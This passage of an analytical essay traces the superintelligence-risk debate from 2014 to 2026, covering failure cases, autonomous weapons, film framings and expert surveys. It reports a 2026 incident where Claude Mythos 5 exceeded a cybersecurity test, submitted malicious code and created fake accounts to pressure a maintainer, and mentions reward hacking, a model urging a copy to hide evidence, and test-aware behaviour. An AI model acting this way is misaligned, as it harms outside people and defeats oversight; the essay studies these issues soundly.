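| Panama overdoses | Use outside the intended conditions | Users adapt machines in ways designers did not expect |
| 2003 blackout | Bug, with several human failures | People may not notice that their monitoring has stopped |
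| Flash crash | Wrong objective, with manipulation | Objectives omit things, and fast machines leave little time to react |
| Tay | Changed conditions and misuse | Designers overlook some kinds of attack |
| Autopilot crash | Use outside the intended conditions | People rely too much on a machine that usually works |
| Risk scores | Disputed objective | A single measure can conflict with other values |

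Most of these systems failed because they were not capable enough. A better guidance computer would have rejected impossible flight data, and a better Autopilot would have seen the lorry. The argument about superintelligence concerns a very capable machine with the wrong goal. None of the seven cases involved such a machine, and none of the systems tried to stop people from correcting them.

Some writers of the period ignored this difference. In *Relying on the Kindness of Machines?*, an article in an American military journal, Eshelman and Derrick (2015) warned about machines that pursue goals against human interests. Their examples of technology approaching this danger included several computer worms, the Stuxnet cyberattack and Heartbleed, a security hole in widely used software. But people wrote the worms and Stuxnet to cause trouble, and Heartbleed was a bug, so none of them shows how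 a machine with a harmless goal might come to harm people.

In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book, Bostrom warns against judging powerful machines by the accidents of weak ones. He imagines a future in which driverless lorries crash and military drones kill civilians. Engineers respond by making the machines more intelligent, the accidents become rarer, and people conclude that more intelligent machines are safer. In his view, this could be true of weak machines, but greater intelligence could make strong machines more dangerous.

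If Bostrom is right, a good safety record for weak machines is little reason to expect smarter machines to be safe. But his reasoning also limits the value of past disasters as warnings. If weak machines crash because they are stupid, their crashes are poor evidence of how smarter machines will behave.

The best reply is that the cases show competent designers making serious mistakes with systems far simpler than a superintelligence would be. Ariane's engineers had considered the variable that destroyed their rocket and judged it safe. Microsoft had expected abuse and tested for it. This supports the premise that people will make serious mistakes in designing a superintelligence.

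The reply supports that premise better than it supports the conclusion. Like DeepMind's collection of cases, the list contains only failures, so it cannot show how often designers succeed. People also learned from most of these failures. Ariane 5 flew more than a hundred times after its first flight, and American regulators began to pause trading in individual shares whose prices moved too quickly. The pattern is that designers often fail to foresee a problem and then correct it after an accident. Whether someone finds this reassuring or alarming depends on whether they expect to survive the first serious mistake with a superintelligence.

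### Two cases from 2026

The driverless cars run by Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, fit the first half of Bostrom's story well. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

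That month, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It paused driverless freeway rides across the country. By the end of November it had issued two safety recalls, and Carscoops reported that one of them still had no fix.

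Failure to recognise a roadblock is a simpler explanation than defiance for a car that drives around the police. If so, the failure resembles the Autopilot crash, because a system that usually works met conditions it could not handle. A more capable car would probably have stopped. Waymo's cars can have an excellent average record and still have trouble in unusual situations. Because they run similar software, several can make the same mistake, as Ariane's two guidance units did.

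An AI model's behavior in a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute is harder to explain as a lack of ability. The institute was testing what Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could do in cybersecurity, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. The model went beyond the test and acted against a real software project, submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

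The institute described its follow-up work in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Researchers replayed the situation and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, but it attacked no less often. When they asked it separately about such an attack, it often said that attacking would be harmful. Ignorance is therefore a poor explanation for its behaviour. The result fits the earlier reply to Loosemore that a machine can understand what people want without being motivated to do it.

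The same month, Anthropic published its own account, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often. Those models also said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to situations they took to be real.

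Of all the deployed or internet-connected systems described here, this one comes closest to competently pursuing a wrong objective. The model planned several steps, used deception and affected people outside the test, and a more capable model could have done the same more effectively. But the testers had removed safeguards that would normally have restrained it. The incident shows that a current model can pursue a task in ways its testers did not want, but not that people would be unable to stop it.

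### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons attracted more public attention in 2015 than any of these accidents. That July, the Future of Life Institute released an open letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. More than a thousand AI and robotics researchers had signed it, along with public figures such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The letter called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Its main example was an armed quadcopter that could search for and kill people who met certain criteria. The letter excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones because humans choose their targets.

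The signatories thought such weapons were feasible within years. They feared an arms race that would make the weapons as cheap and common as Kalashnikov rifles, and expected dictators, terrorists and warlords to use them for assassinations and ethnic killings. Their argument is mainly about misuse and competition between states, since the weapons would be doing what their owners wanted.

Bates reports that participants at the Harvard workshop asked whether people should fear autonomous weapons because they might become "too smart" or because they were "too stupid" to obey the laws of war. Those laws require a commander to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and some experts doubted that anyone could automate this judgement.

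*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), by the former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre, concentrated on accidents. In 2003, highly automated American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in Iraq, killing three crew members. Scharre argued that a fully autonomous weapon could repeat such a mistake many times before anyone stopped it. He also compared a clash between rival autonomous weapons to a flash crash, but one that no exchange could interrupt with a five-second pause.

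Nearly everyone at the Harvard workshop wanted governments to negotiate a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but they disagreed about whether it would work. Some thought a ban would mainly help armed groups that ignored it. Others replied that without a ban, armies would mass-produce the weapons and the same groups would buy them cheaply on the black market. Some participants argued that machines could reduce deaths in war, while others worried that a country would go to war more readily if it risked fewer of its own soldiers. Enforcement would be difficult because only the user may know whether a weapon chose its own target.

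On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. According to the Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026), experts have two years to draw up a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

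## How the argument was separated from science fiction

By 2014 most people knew about dangerous machines from films, in which a computer typically becomes conscious, turns against its makers and sends robots to kill them. Writers who took the risk seriously had to explain how their argument differed, and they usually said the danger required no consciousness, malice or robot bodies. They also used these films to get people's attention.

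### Borrowing from films

In May 2014 Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* in The Independent, a British newspaper. They opened with the film *Transcendence*, then in cinemas, in which Johnny Depp plays an AI researcher. They wrote that the film made it tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as "mere science fiction", but that doing so might be "our worst mistake in history".

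They used the film again to explain the intelligence explosion, which Depp's character calls "transcendence", but warned that a real one might go differently. They also wrote that humanity was preparing for AI as if an alien civilisation had announced that it would arrive in a few decades and people had replied, "OK, call us when you get here". They complained that hardly anyone did serious research on the problem outside a few non-profit institutes, one of which Tegmark had helped to found.

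Omohundro's paper with the chess robot came out the same year. Its publisher, Taylor & Francis, promoted it with a press release headed *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?* In the *Terminator* films, Judgment Day is when a military computer network, Skynet, starts a nuclear war. In the release, the publisher compared Omohundro's argument to a *Terminator* plot and joked that a beaten chess computer could be "a very sore loser". The joke is misleading because Omohundro's robot has no feelings about losing.

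The comparison with Skynet is apt in one respect. Although Skynet builds robots and HAL 9000, the spaceship computer in *2001*, talks like a person, both have much the same reason to attack as the chess robot, which is to avoid being switched off. In the second *Terminator* film, Skynet attacks after its frightened operators try to shut it down. HAL starts killing the crew after it learns that two of them may disconnect it, and it says the mission is too important for them to jeopardise.

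The British computer scientist Wilks (2019) argued in a lecture that science fiction had helped motivate Bostrom's revival of the idea of superintelligence. The idea also influenced science fiction through I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion in 1965 and advised Kubrick on *2001*.

### When proponents drew the distinctions

The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* is the best-known list of differences between the argument and science fiction. It mocks newspaper articles about the rise of the robots, usually illustrated with an armed metal monster, by saying that they "succinctly summarize the scenario that AI researchers don't worry about". According to the institute, that scenario combines misconceptions about consciousness, evil and robots.

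The list is undated, and its recommended reading includes talks from a 2017 conference, so its exact wording in 2016 is uncertain. The Future of Life Institute also published the text on a longer web page, *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. That page was among the institute's most popular in 2016 and had about 600,000 visits in 2017, according to the institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018).

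Most of the ideas are older than the list. In *Let's Get Prepared!*, Tegmark (2015) wrote that people control tigers by being smarter, and that people who build a dam may flood an anthill without hating ants. The institute's *AI FAQ*, published in October 2015, added that a dangerous machine would need "merely an internet connection". In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in November 2016, Dafoe and Russell wrote that the risk need not come from "spontaneous malevolent consciousness". The list's other famous comparison, with a heat-seeking missile, is harder to date, but it was in use by October 2017, when the writer Émile Torres credited it to Olle Häggström.

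The institute still used some film imagery. Its recommended reading includes two articles about *Transcendence* and an e-book with a "Terminator" scenario that it calls more plausible than the film's. The *FAQ* also describes advanced AI systems as literally having "a mind of their own", which encourages the picture the institute was trying to correct.

### Danger without consciousness

MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) quotes the philosopher John Searle's 2014 review of Bostrom's book. Searle argued that a superintelligence could set out to destroy people only if it had a real motive, and that having a real motive requires consciousness. Since computers are not conscious, he saw no danger of their deciding to kill anyone. He accepted that a person could program robots to kill every human they recognised.

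The Future of Life Institute argued that a pedestrian hit by a driverless car is hurt just as badly whether or not the car is conscious. It also argued that a heat-seeking missile's behaviour is most simply explained by saying it has the goal of hitting its target. Denying that machines can have goals would not make the missile less dangerous to someone it was chasing.

The missile shows that a machine can pursue a goal dangerously without any inner experience. But it doesn't fully answer Searle, because people gave the missile its goal. He had already accepted that people could program machines to kill, but denied that a machine could come to do so on its own.

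Häggström gives a better example in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?* A chess program evaluates positions using many numerical settings. It plays many fast games against versions of itself and keeps the settings that win. It may come to score certain positions highly when both its rooks are on the same column of the board, and it will tend to move its rooks there, although no programmer told it to.

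If Searle is right, a chess program does not really want its rooks on a particular column, even though it moves them there. Häggström therefore says it has a "z-desire", where z stands for "zombie", the philosophers' term for an imaginary being that behaves like a person but has no experiences. In Häggström's view, a paperclip-making machine could likewise form a z-desire to get rid of people.

The argument does not require a machine to be conscious. The formula for expected utility does not refer to experience, and Bostrom deliberately left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious when he defined the term. But the argument still assumes that an unconscious machine could plan in the wider world as well as a chess program plans on a board.

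MIRI conceded that nobody understands consciousness well enough to be sure that human-level planning doesn't require it. If it does, then either computers can never plan that well or the ones that do will be conscious. Searle cannot easily argue that computers can never plan at a human level, because according to Häggström he has admitted that a computer program could in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain.

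MIRI also suggested that learning that a machine was conscious would not necessarily change what people should expect it to do, though they would have to consider its welfare. Consciousness could still affect its behaviour, for instance if a machine that could suffer came to sympathise with others that suffer. The argument shows only that a machine could be dangerous without being conscious.

### Harm without malice

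Hawking gave the most widely reported version of the anthill comparison in October 2015, when he answered questions on Reddit. One questioner said people interpreted his views as a belief in "Terminator-style" evil AI. He replied that the real risk "isn't malice but competence", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project probably doesn't hate ants, he said, but will flood an anthill that is in the way.

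The Independent reported Stephen Hawking's warning under the headline *Artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity when it gets too clever as humans will be like ants*. The article included his distinction between malice and competence, but the headline left it out.

Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to stop the roboticist even though it does not hate him, so the argument does not depend on malice. Yudkowsky made the same point in a line that MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* quotes: the AI neither loves nor hates you, "but you are made of atoms it can use for something else". Leaving aggression out of a machine is therefore not enough to make it safe.

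The anthill comparison has limits. People have flooded and paved over many anthills without endangering ants as a whole. A dam builder stops after flooding one valley, so indifference alone leads only to local destruction. To threaten everyone, a machine would need a goal that always benefits from more resources, or a reason to treat all people as obstacles. Ants also did not create people or shape their goals, whereas developers can try to give a machine goals that include human welfare.

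The comparison also casts the machine as a human being, which is odd in an argument against imagining machines as human. People have mixed motives and sometimes move a road to protect a rare animal, whereas a paperclip maximiser would do this only if it led to more paperclips.

A chess robot without malice is also as dangerous to the roboticist as one with it. If the robot decides to stop him permanently, it may study his habits, deceive him and wait for a good opportunity, as an enemy who hated him would, though for different reasons.

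### Control without a robot body

According to the *FAQ*, a machine with human-level intelligence could affect the world without a body by making money on financial markets, inventing things, breaking into computers, and paying or manipulating people to act for it. The AI model Claude Mythos 5 did something similar on a small scale in the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test, where it needed only internet access to attack a real software project and pressure its maintainer.

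The tiger comparison is meant to show that intelligence can bring control over something much stronger. But a clever, unarmed person who meets a tiger will probably lose. People control tigers with fences, guns and vehicles, which large numbers of them developed over many generations and made with their hands. The comparison therefore supports the narrower claim that the more intelligent side tends to gain control if it has time, can cooperate and can make things.

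A machine with no body would have to get people to act for it or control equipment already connected to a network. *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (Torres, 2017) suggests that its "fingers" would include laboratory equipment, satellites and the global economy. The argument thus still depends on physical machinery, and it assumes that a superintelligence could gain control of enough of it through persuasion, payment or hacking before people cut off its access.

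Time might be less of an obstacle for a fast machine. Torres calculates that a computer simulation of a human brain could complete an eight-year doctorate in less than five minutes. Eight years is about 4.2 million minutes, so this is roughly right if the simulation runs a million times faster than a brain. But the calculation holds only for reading and thinking. A biologist also has to wait for cells to grow, however fast the biologist thinks. A machine that depends on people to run its experiments would have to wait for them as well.

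### Starting from existing systems

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues left superintelligence out of their argument, whereas others had kept it and removed consciousness, malice and robots. They wrote that extreme scenarios were unnecessary for a useful discussion of accidents and could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They instead described accidents as practical problems with the machine learning of the time, and illustrated them with the office-cleaning robot.

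Testing safety problems in simulations made many disagreements easier to settle. Two researchers who disagree about superintelligence can still build a simulated office, penalise a robot for breaking things and check whether it still breaks a vase. Their results do not depend on whether machines will ever surpass people or improve themselves rapidly. The approach also gave engineers who disliked talk of human extinction a reason to work on safety.

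But the approach left out much of what could turn an accident into a catastrophe, such as a machine that understands people well enough to deceive them or resist correction. Amodei and colleagues only briefly mentioned machines that prevent people from shutting them down, calling this "an interesting problem in its own right". They also wrote that an agent may have to be fairly sophisticated to hack its reward in a dangerous way, and that this might explain why so few people had studied the problem. The examples available for study in 2016 were therefore mostly harmless.

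Researchers who used this approach had to assume that lessons from weak systems would apply to stronger ones. Amodei and colleagues expected the same basic problems to become more important as AI improved. So far they have been right about reward hacking, which spread from a boat in a video game to language models that search for hidden answers. But the boat program circled in full view of its developers, so an experiment with it could not have prepared anyone for what OpenAI reported about one of its models, which had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

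### Lanier's religion and the "actuator"

Some critics thought the argument remained a myth even without the robots. In *The Myth Of AI* (2014), Jaron Lanier, an American computer scientist and musician, compared belief in superintelligence to a religion. He thought believers in both expected an end of days, after which a supremely powerful being would rule the world and people would live in awe of it.

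Lanier argued that the idea of AI does economic harm by enriching whoever owns the largest computers, much as people who believed they were serving a god often enriched a class of priests. His main example was automatic translation, which companies present as the work of an artificial mind. The programs depend on examples from millions of human translators. Companies have to collect new examples every day because slang and current events change, and they do so without paying the translators.

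The religious comparison may explain why the idea of superintelligence appeals to people, but it does not identify a false premise in the argument. Wilks's point about science fiction has the same weakness, since a person can come to believe something true because of a film. Lanier's economic complaint is stronger. It does not depend on the religious comparison, and it applies whether or not superintelligence is possible. Language models have made it more relevant because they learn from enormous quantities of other people's writing.

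*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes a related warning from the researchers Johnson and Verdicchio that debates about AI risk can mistake the autonomy of machines for that of the people whose decisions cause the harm.

Lanier also offered a thought experiment. Suppose someone invents a small, cheap assassination drone that anyone can make on a 3D printer. In one version, teenagers or terrorists print large numbers of them and kill people at random. In the other, an AI program takes over the printers and does the same. Lanier saw no important difference between the two. In his view, the danger comes from the *actuator*, the device that acts on the physical world, so society should stop such drones from spreading. He thought that worrying about the program distracted people from this political problem.

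MIRI replied that this was like saying humans rule the planet because of their actuators and not because of their intelligence.

Lanier's conclusion follows mainly from his stipulation that the drones behave identically in both versions of the example, which makes it irrelevant who directs them. In reality, who directs the drones affects how many there are, how well they find their targets and whether anyone can stop them. The police can arrest teenagers, but a program may have copies on computers in several countries. MIRI's reply is also too simple, because serious harm requires both intelligence and some means of acting.

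Lanier's remedy has the advantage that nobody has to settle the dispute about superintelligence first. Keeping killer drones scarce protects people from terrorists, faulty software and hostile machines alike. The remedy works less well for equipment with many ordinary uses. If an internet connection is enough to do harm, controlling every actuator would mean controlling email, online banking and much else that people want machines to use.

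The Future of Life Institute campaigned on both problems. In 2017 it released *Slaughterbots*, a short dramatised film about swarms of tiny armed drones much like the ones Lanier had imagined. The institute counted about 100 articles about the film in its annual report. It had previously complained about pictures of armed robots, but its own fiction about them attracted attention. The robots in the film were directed by people, however, and were weapons that engineers might soon be able to build.

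### Shermer and the published reply

Michael Shermer also wrote, in Skeptic magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence is Not an Existential Threat*, that fears of AI go beyond the Golem and Frankenstein's monster but are still versions of "one of the oldest myths in history", in which people play God and lose control of what they make. Pinker had similarly written of a "recurring anxiety that our knowledge will doom us" in Edge's *What do you think about machines that think?* (2015).

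Shermer distinguished "amoral" machines from "malevolent" ones. But in a shorter version, published in Scientific American as *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (March 2017), he argued that a computer could want to turn the world into paperclips only if it had emotions. He quoted the science writer Michael Chorost, who thought that an AI that wanted anything would become subject to rewards and punishments, including punishment by people.

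Torres replied in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a bulldozer with its throttle wedged forward by a shoe could wreck a city without having feelings. But the bulldozer isn't pursuing a goal, so the example reveals little about machines that do. OpenAI's boat program is a better example because it pursued points, and its behavior can be explained without supposing that it enjoyed them.

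Chorost was right that people can use rewards and penalties to influence such a machine, and developers do so every day. But a machine that scores badly when people punish it can improve its score by behaving well, hiding its bad behaviour, or preventing the punishment. Which it chooses depends on what it can do and how closely people are watching.

Torres's reply also has a weakness. Torres warned that a superintelligence might behave in ways people are "fundamentally unable to predict", but also predicted that it would treat people as builders treat ants. Both can be true only if some conclusions, such as that resources are useful, hold for almost any goal. The reply therefore depends on the disputed arguments about instrumental goals, which Torres mostly took for granted.

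Shermer also cited the "zero percent historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions". This record is poor evidence about extinction, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction, so the rate would be zero whether the risk had been tiny or large. It is better evidence against people who confidently predict lesser catastrophes, since survivors can check those predictions.

### What a thought experiment can show

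Defenders of the paperclip story say that it isolates a mechanism and was never meant to predict an event. Physicists similarly imagine a ball rolling down a frictionless slope, though no such slope exists, to show the effect of gravity by itself. They can then add friction and compare the result with a real ball.

This is a fair defence of the story. It also shows that a thought experiment differs from a film plot because readers can change one assumption and work out what follows, as Stuart Armstrong did when he gave his widget-making AI a modest target.

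Someone who defends the story as a thought experiment cannot also use it as evidence that catastrophe is likely. The story leaves out human supervision, rival machines and the years of development before a machine becomes powerful, any of which might matter much more than friction does to a rolling ball. Nobody has a real superintelligence to compare the story with.

The Future of Life Institute also illustrated the same mechanism with examples that don't end in the destruction of the world. The *FAQ* describes someone who must reduce traffic congestion in San Francisco whatever the consequences, and could do so by closing the bridges from 5 to 10 every morning. Elsewhere, the institute described an obedient car that takes its passenger to the airport as fast as possible and arrives "chased by helicopters and covered in vomit". Readers are unlikely to mistake either example for a prediction,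 but the examples also give them less reason to worry, since a closed bridge can reopen the next day.

### What newspapers printed

Proponents often blamed journalists for the confusion with films. Tegmark complained that within a day of the January 2015 open letter, the media had called it "apocalyptic" and said it warned of a robot uprising. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) criticised CNET and the BBC for alarming headlines, and pointed out that neither had quoted the researchers behind the letter. Bart Selman, a computer scientist who contributed to the letter, said he and his colleagues were trying to show the press that an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us".

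Elon Musk then announced a $10 million donation for research that the institute would administer, and spoke of outcomes from which civilisation might not recover. Popular Science had to qualify its own article, adding that it had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence. The alarming headlines had misdescribed the letter, but they came closer to describing what some of its supporters feared.

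In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) measured one newspaper's overall coverage of AI, which complaints about particular headlines do not show. They collected more than 3 million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to mid-2016 and picked out over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was about AI and marked any hopes or fears it expressed from a list.

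Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. Coverage of AI rose sharply from 2009, and both kinds became more common. The share of AI articles that mentioned a loss of human control more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. The newspaper associated AI with science fiction most strongly in the early 1990s, long before Bostrom's book.

The workers marked the fear of losing control of AI only 231 times in thirty years, so a few articles could change the result for a single year. Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph if even one of the three workers marked it. When they checked this rule on a different subject, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not fit. They also found a similar rise in loss-of-control comments on Reddit between 2010 and 2015, which makes it less likely that the trend was limited to one newspaper.

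The study cannot show whether journalists understood the distinctions proponents were drawing. Fast and Horvitz defined loss of control with the examples of Skynet and *Ex Machina*, a 2015 film about a humanlike robot. Articles about a badly chosen objective and articles about a robot uprising would both count as loss of control. The study also covered only text, so it did not measure the pictures of armed robots that annoyed Tegmark.

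Later studies differ on the tone of news coverage of AI. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares two earlier studies. Garvey and Maskal (2020) found no negative bias in *New York Times* coverage from 1956 to 2018, or in a broader sample from three months of 2017 and 2018. Nguyen and Hekman (2022) found that coverage became gradually more negative during the 2010s, but they used a different mix of sources, which *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) lists as the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and the technology publications *Wired* and *Gizmodo*.

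The 2024 study of ChatGPT's effect found a very large increase in news about AI after the chatbot's release in November 2022, including in outlets that had previously paid the subject little attention. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) notes that several other studies also found a sharp rise, while research on whether an outlet's politics affects how it presents AI has had mixed results.

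## Timing, expert opinion and the charge of distraction

Many AI researchers of the mid-2010s thought that a superintelligent machine was too far off to be worth anyone's time, though they did not dispute how it might do harm. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known version of this objection in an interview in February 2015, now published as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". Mars might have that problem hundreds of years from now, he said, but nobody could usefully work on it yet.

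### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng claimed that dangerous AI was very distant, perhaps hundreds or thousands of years away. He pointed out that translation programs had processed nearly all the text that exists in both English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated worse than people who had read a fraction of it. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different methods. He also said he did not know how to work productively on something so remote.

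Ng repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016, just after AlphaGo had won its first game against Lee Sedol. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reports that he did not object to others forming committees to study the danger, but did not want to sit on one.

The Future of Life Institute replied that some safety problems are so hard that they may take decades to solve, so researchers should start on them well before anyone switches on an advanced AI. It added that Ng did care about AI safety but gave priority to short-term problems because he expected advanced AI later than others did.

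Some invented dates show how the reply works. Suppose the safety research takes 25 years, so work begun in 2016 is ready in 2041. Researchers can wait until 2055 to begin if superintelligence arrives in 2080, but starting in 2016 is already six years too late if it arrives in 2035. Someone who gives the later date a probability of 80 percent and the earlier one 20 percent expects it, on average, in 2071. Work begun in 2016 would be ready 30 years before that average date, yet it would still have a one-in-five chance of being too late. The decision to begin therefore depends more on the early dates a person cannot rule out than on their best guess.

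This does not answer Ng's other claim, that nobody knows what to prepare for, in which case early work would be wasted. Bostrom's institute at Oxford thought researchers did know. Its 2016 submission to the White House, reproduced in part in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), listed four "shovel ready" topics: overseeing systems when feedback is rare, interrupting them safely, preventing reward hacking, and learning from people's behaviour what they want.

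Ten years later, the record of that early work is mixed. Reward hacking still occurs in the leading language models, so the people who studied it in 2016 had picked a real problem. But Orseau and Armstrong's results about interruption may not apply to how developers now train language models. Few people in 2016 were preparing for systems that would learn what people want from ordinary text, so Ng was partly right that researchers would struggle to prepare for machines they could not yet describe.

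### Etzioni's question

Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to find out what experts thought. In March 2016, on his behalf, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous survey to 193 of its fellows, researchers whom it honours for long and significant contributions to the field. The survey had one question. It quoted a definition of superintelligence from Bostrom and asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty fellows replied, or 41 percent. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, a page from a research group that collects forecasts about AI, gives the results:

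| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under a headline to the effect that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and so counted 92.5 percent of the fellows as agreeing with him. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* quotes some of their comments. One fellow expected superintelligence to take centuries, "But not never." Another called Bostrom a "professional scare monger" and was tempted to compare him to Donald Trump.

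Dafoe and Russell answered in the same magazine. They objected mainly that Etzioni had used a survey about when superintelligence would arrive to draw a conclusion about its danger. A person can expect superintelligence in forty years and still be very worried about it. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, so Etzioni had counted him as unconcerned, although he was one of the most prominent people in the field to worry about superintelligence. By Etzioni's reasoning, they wrote, people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Bostrom had not claimed that superintelligence was close, and he thought the experts in his own survey gave too little weight to late dates.

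Dafoe and Russell also warned against assuming that a powerful technology will never arrive. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Within a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good reply to the 20 fellows who answered "never", but it is a single case. A sceptic can cite fusion power and flying cars as technologies that were predicted but have not arrived. The first working reactor also took another nine years to build, so physicists had some warning.

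In his reply on 2 November, Etzioni apologised for printing the comparison with Trump and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He defended his article for bringing data to the question and said that "time will tell" about the remaining disagreements. He did not explain how a question about dates could measure concern, and Dafoe and Russell were clearly right on this point. His survey is still useful evidence that experts in 2016 did not think superintelligence was imminent.

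### Asking about the danger directly

Dafoe and Russell preferred an earlier survey that had asked about good and bad outcomes. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with the broad abilities of a person), members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited living authors in the field. Müller and Bostrom asked when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They then asked respondents to assume such machines would exist and to assign probabilities totaling 100 percent to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

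| Group | Replies | Median year for an even chance | Average probability of "on balance bad" | Average probability of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 17% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 12% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 13% | 6% |
| Most cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 13% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 13% | 18% |

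The two bad outcomes add up to 31 percent, which Müller and Bostrom reported as about a one-in-three chance of a bad result. That figure depends heavily on whom they asked. Among the most cited authors, the total is 21 percent. The AGI group, which supplied 42 percent of the replies, was the most worried about catastrophe. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, pointed out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts, and that AGI specialists might tend to expect AGI early.

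Dafoe and Russell had relied on this last group when they wrote that more than half of the respondents gave a bad outcome a probability of at least 15 percent. The group had 29 respondents, so more than half could be as few as 15 people.

People who thought the subject was nonsense may also have ignored the questionnaire. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused to answer what he called "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom wrote again to 28 people who had not replied and pressed them to answer. Three did, and they did not generally expect human-level AI later than the other respondents, but three people are too few to rule out this bias. The invitation also said that the results would appear in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which may have discouraged some of his critics from answering.

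AI Impacts ran a larger survey in May and June 2016 and did not reveal its subject in the invitation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted, or 21 percent, responded. All had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey set a higher standard for the machines, which had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median researcher gave a 10 percent probability to a bad outcome and 5 percent to an extremely bad one "(e.g., human extinction)". Respondents were more hopeful than fearful overall, with medians of 25 percent for a good outcome and 20 percent for an extremely good one.

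The 5 percent here and the 18 percent in the earlier survey are closer than they look, because Müller and Bostrom reported averages and Grace and colleagues reported medians. A few very high answers can raise an average a great deal without changing the median. If five people answer 0, 1, 5, 10 and 74 percent, for example, their median is 5 and their average is 18.

Grace and colleagues also showed respondents Russell's summary of the argument, which describes omitted variables and a machine that protects itself and gathers resources, and asked whether it pointed at an important problem. Seventy percent said that the problem was at least moderately important. But 63 percent said that working on it now was "less valuable" or "much less valuable" than working on other problems in AI.

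These two answers show that in 2016 most researchers thought Russell had found a real problem, and most also agreed with Ng that it could wait. Each side could therefore cite the answer that supported it. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) saw "broad support" for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments. It correctly noted that a third of researchers thought the problem at least as valuable to work on as others in the field, but almost two thirds disagreed.

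Nearly half of the respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, and only about one in nine wanted less. But the question defined such research broadly enough to include making machine-learning programs easier to understand, which many people would support without fearing superintelligence.

### How much the wording mattered

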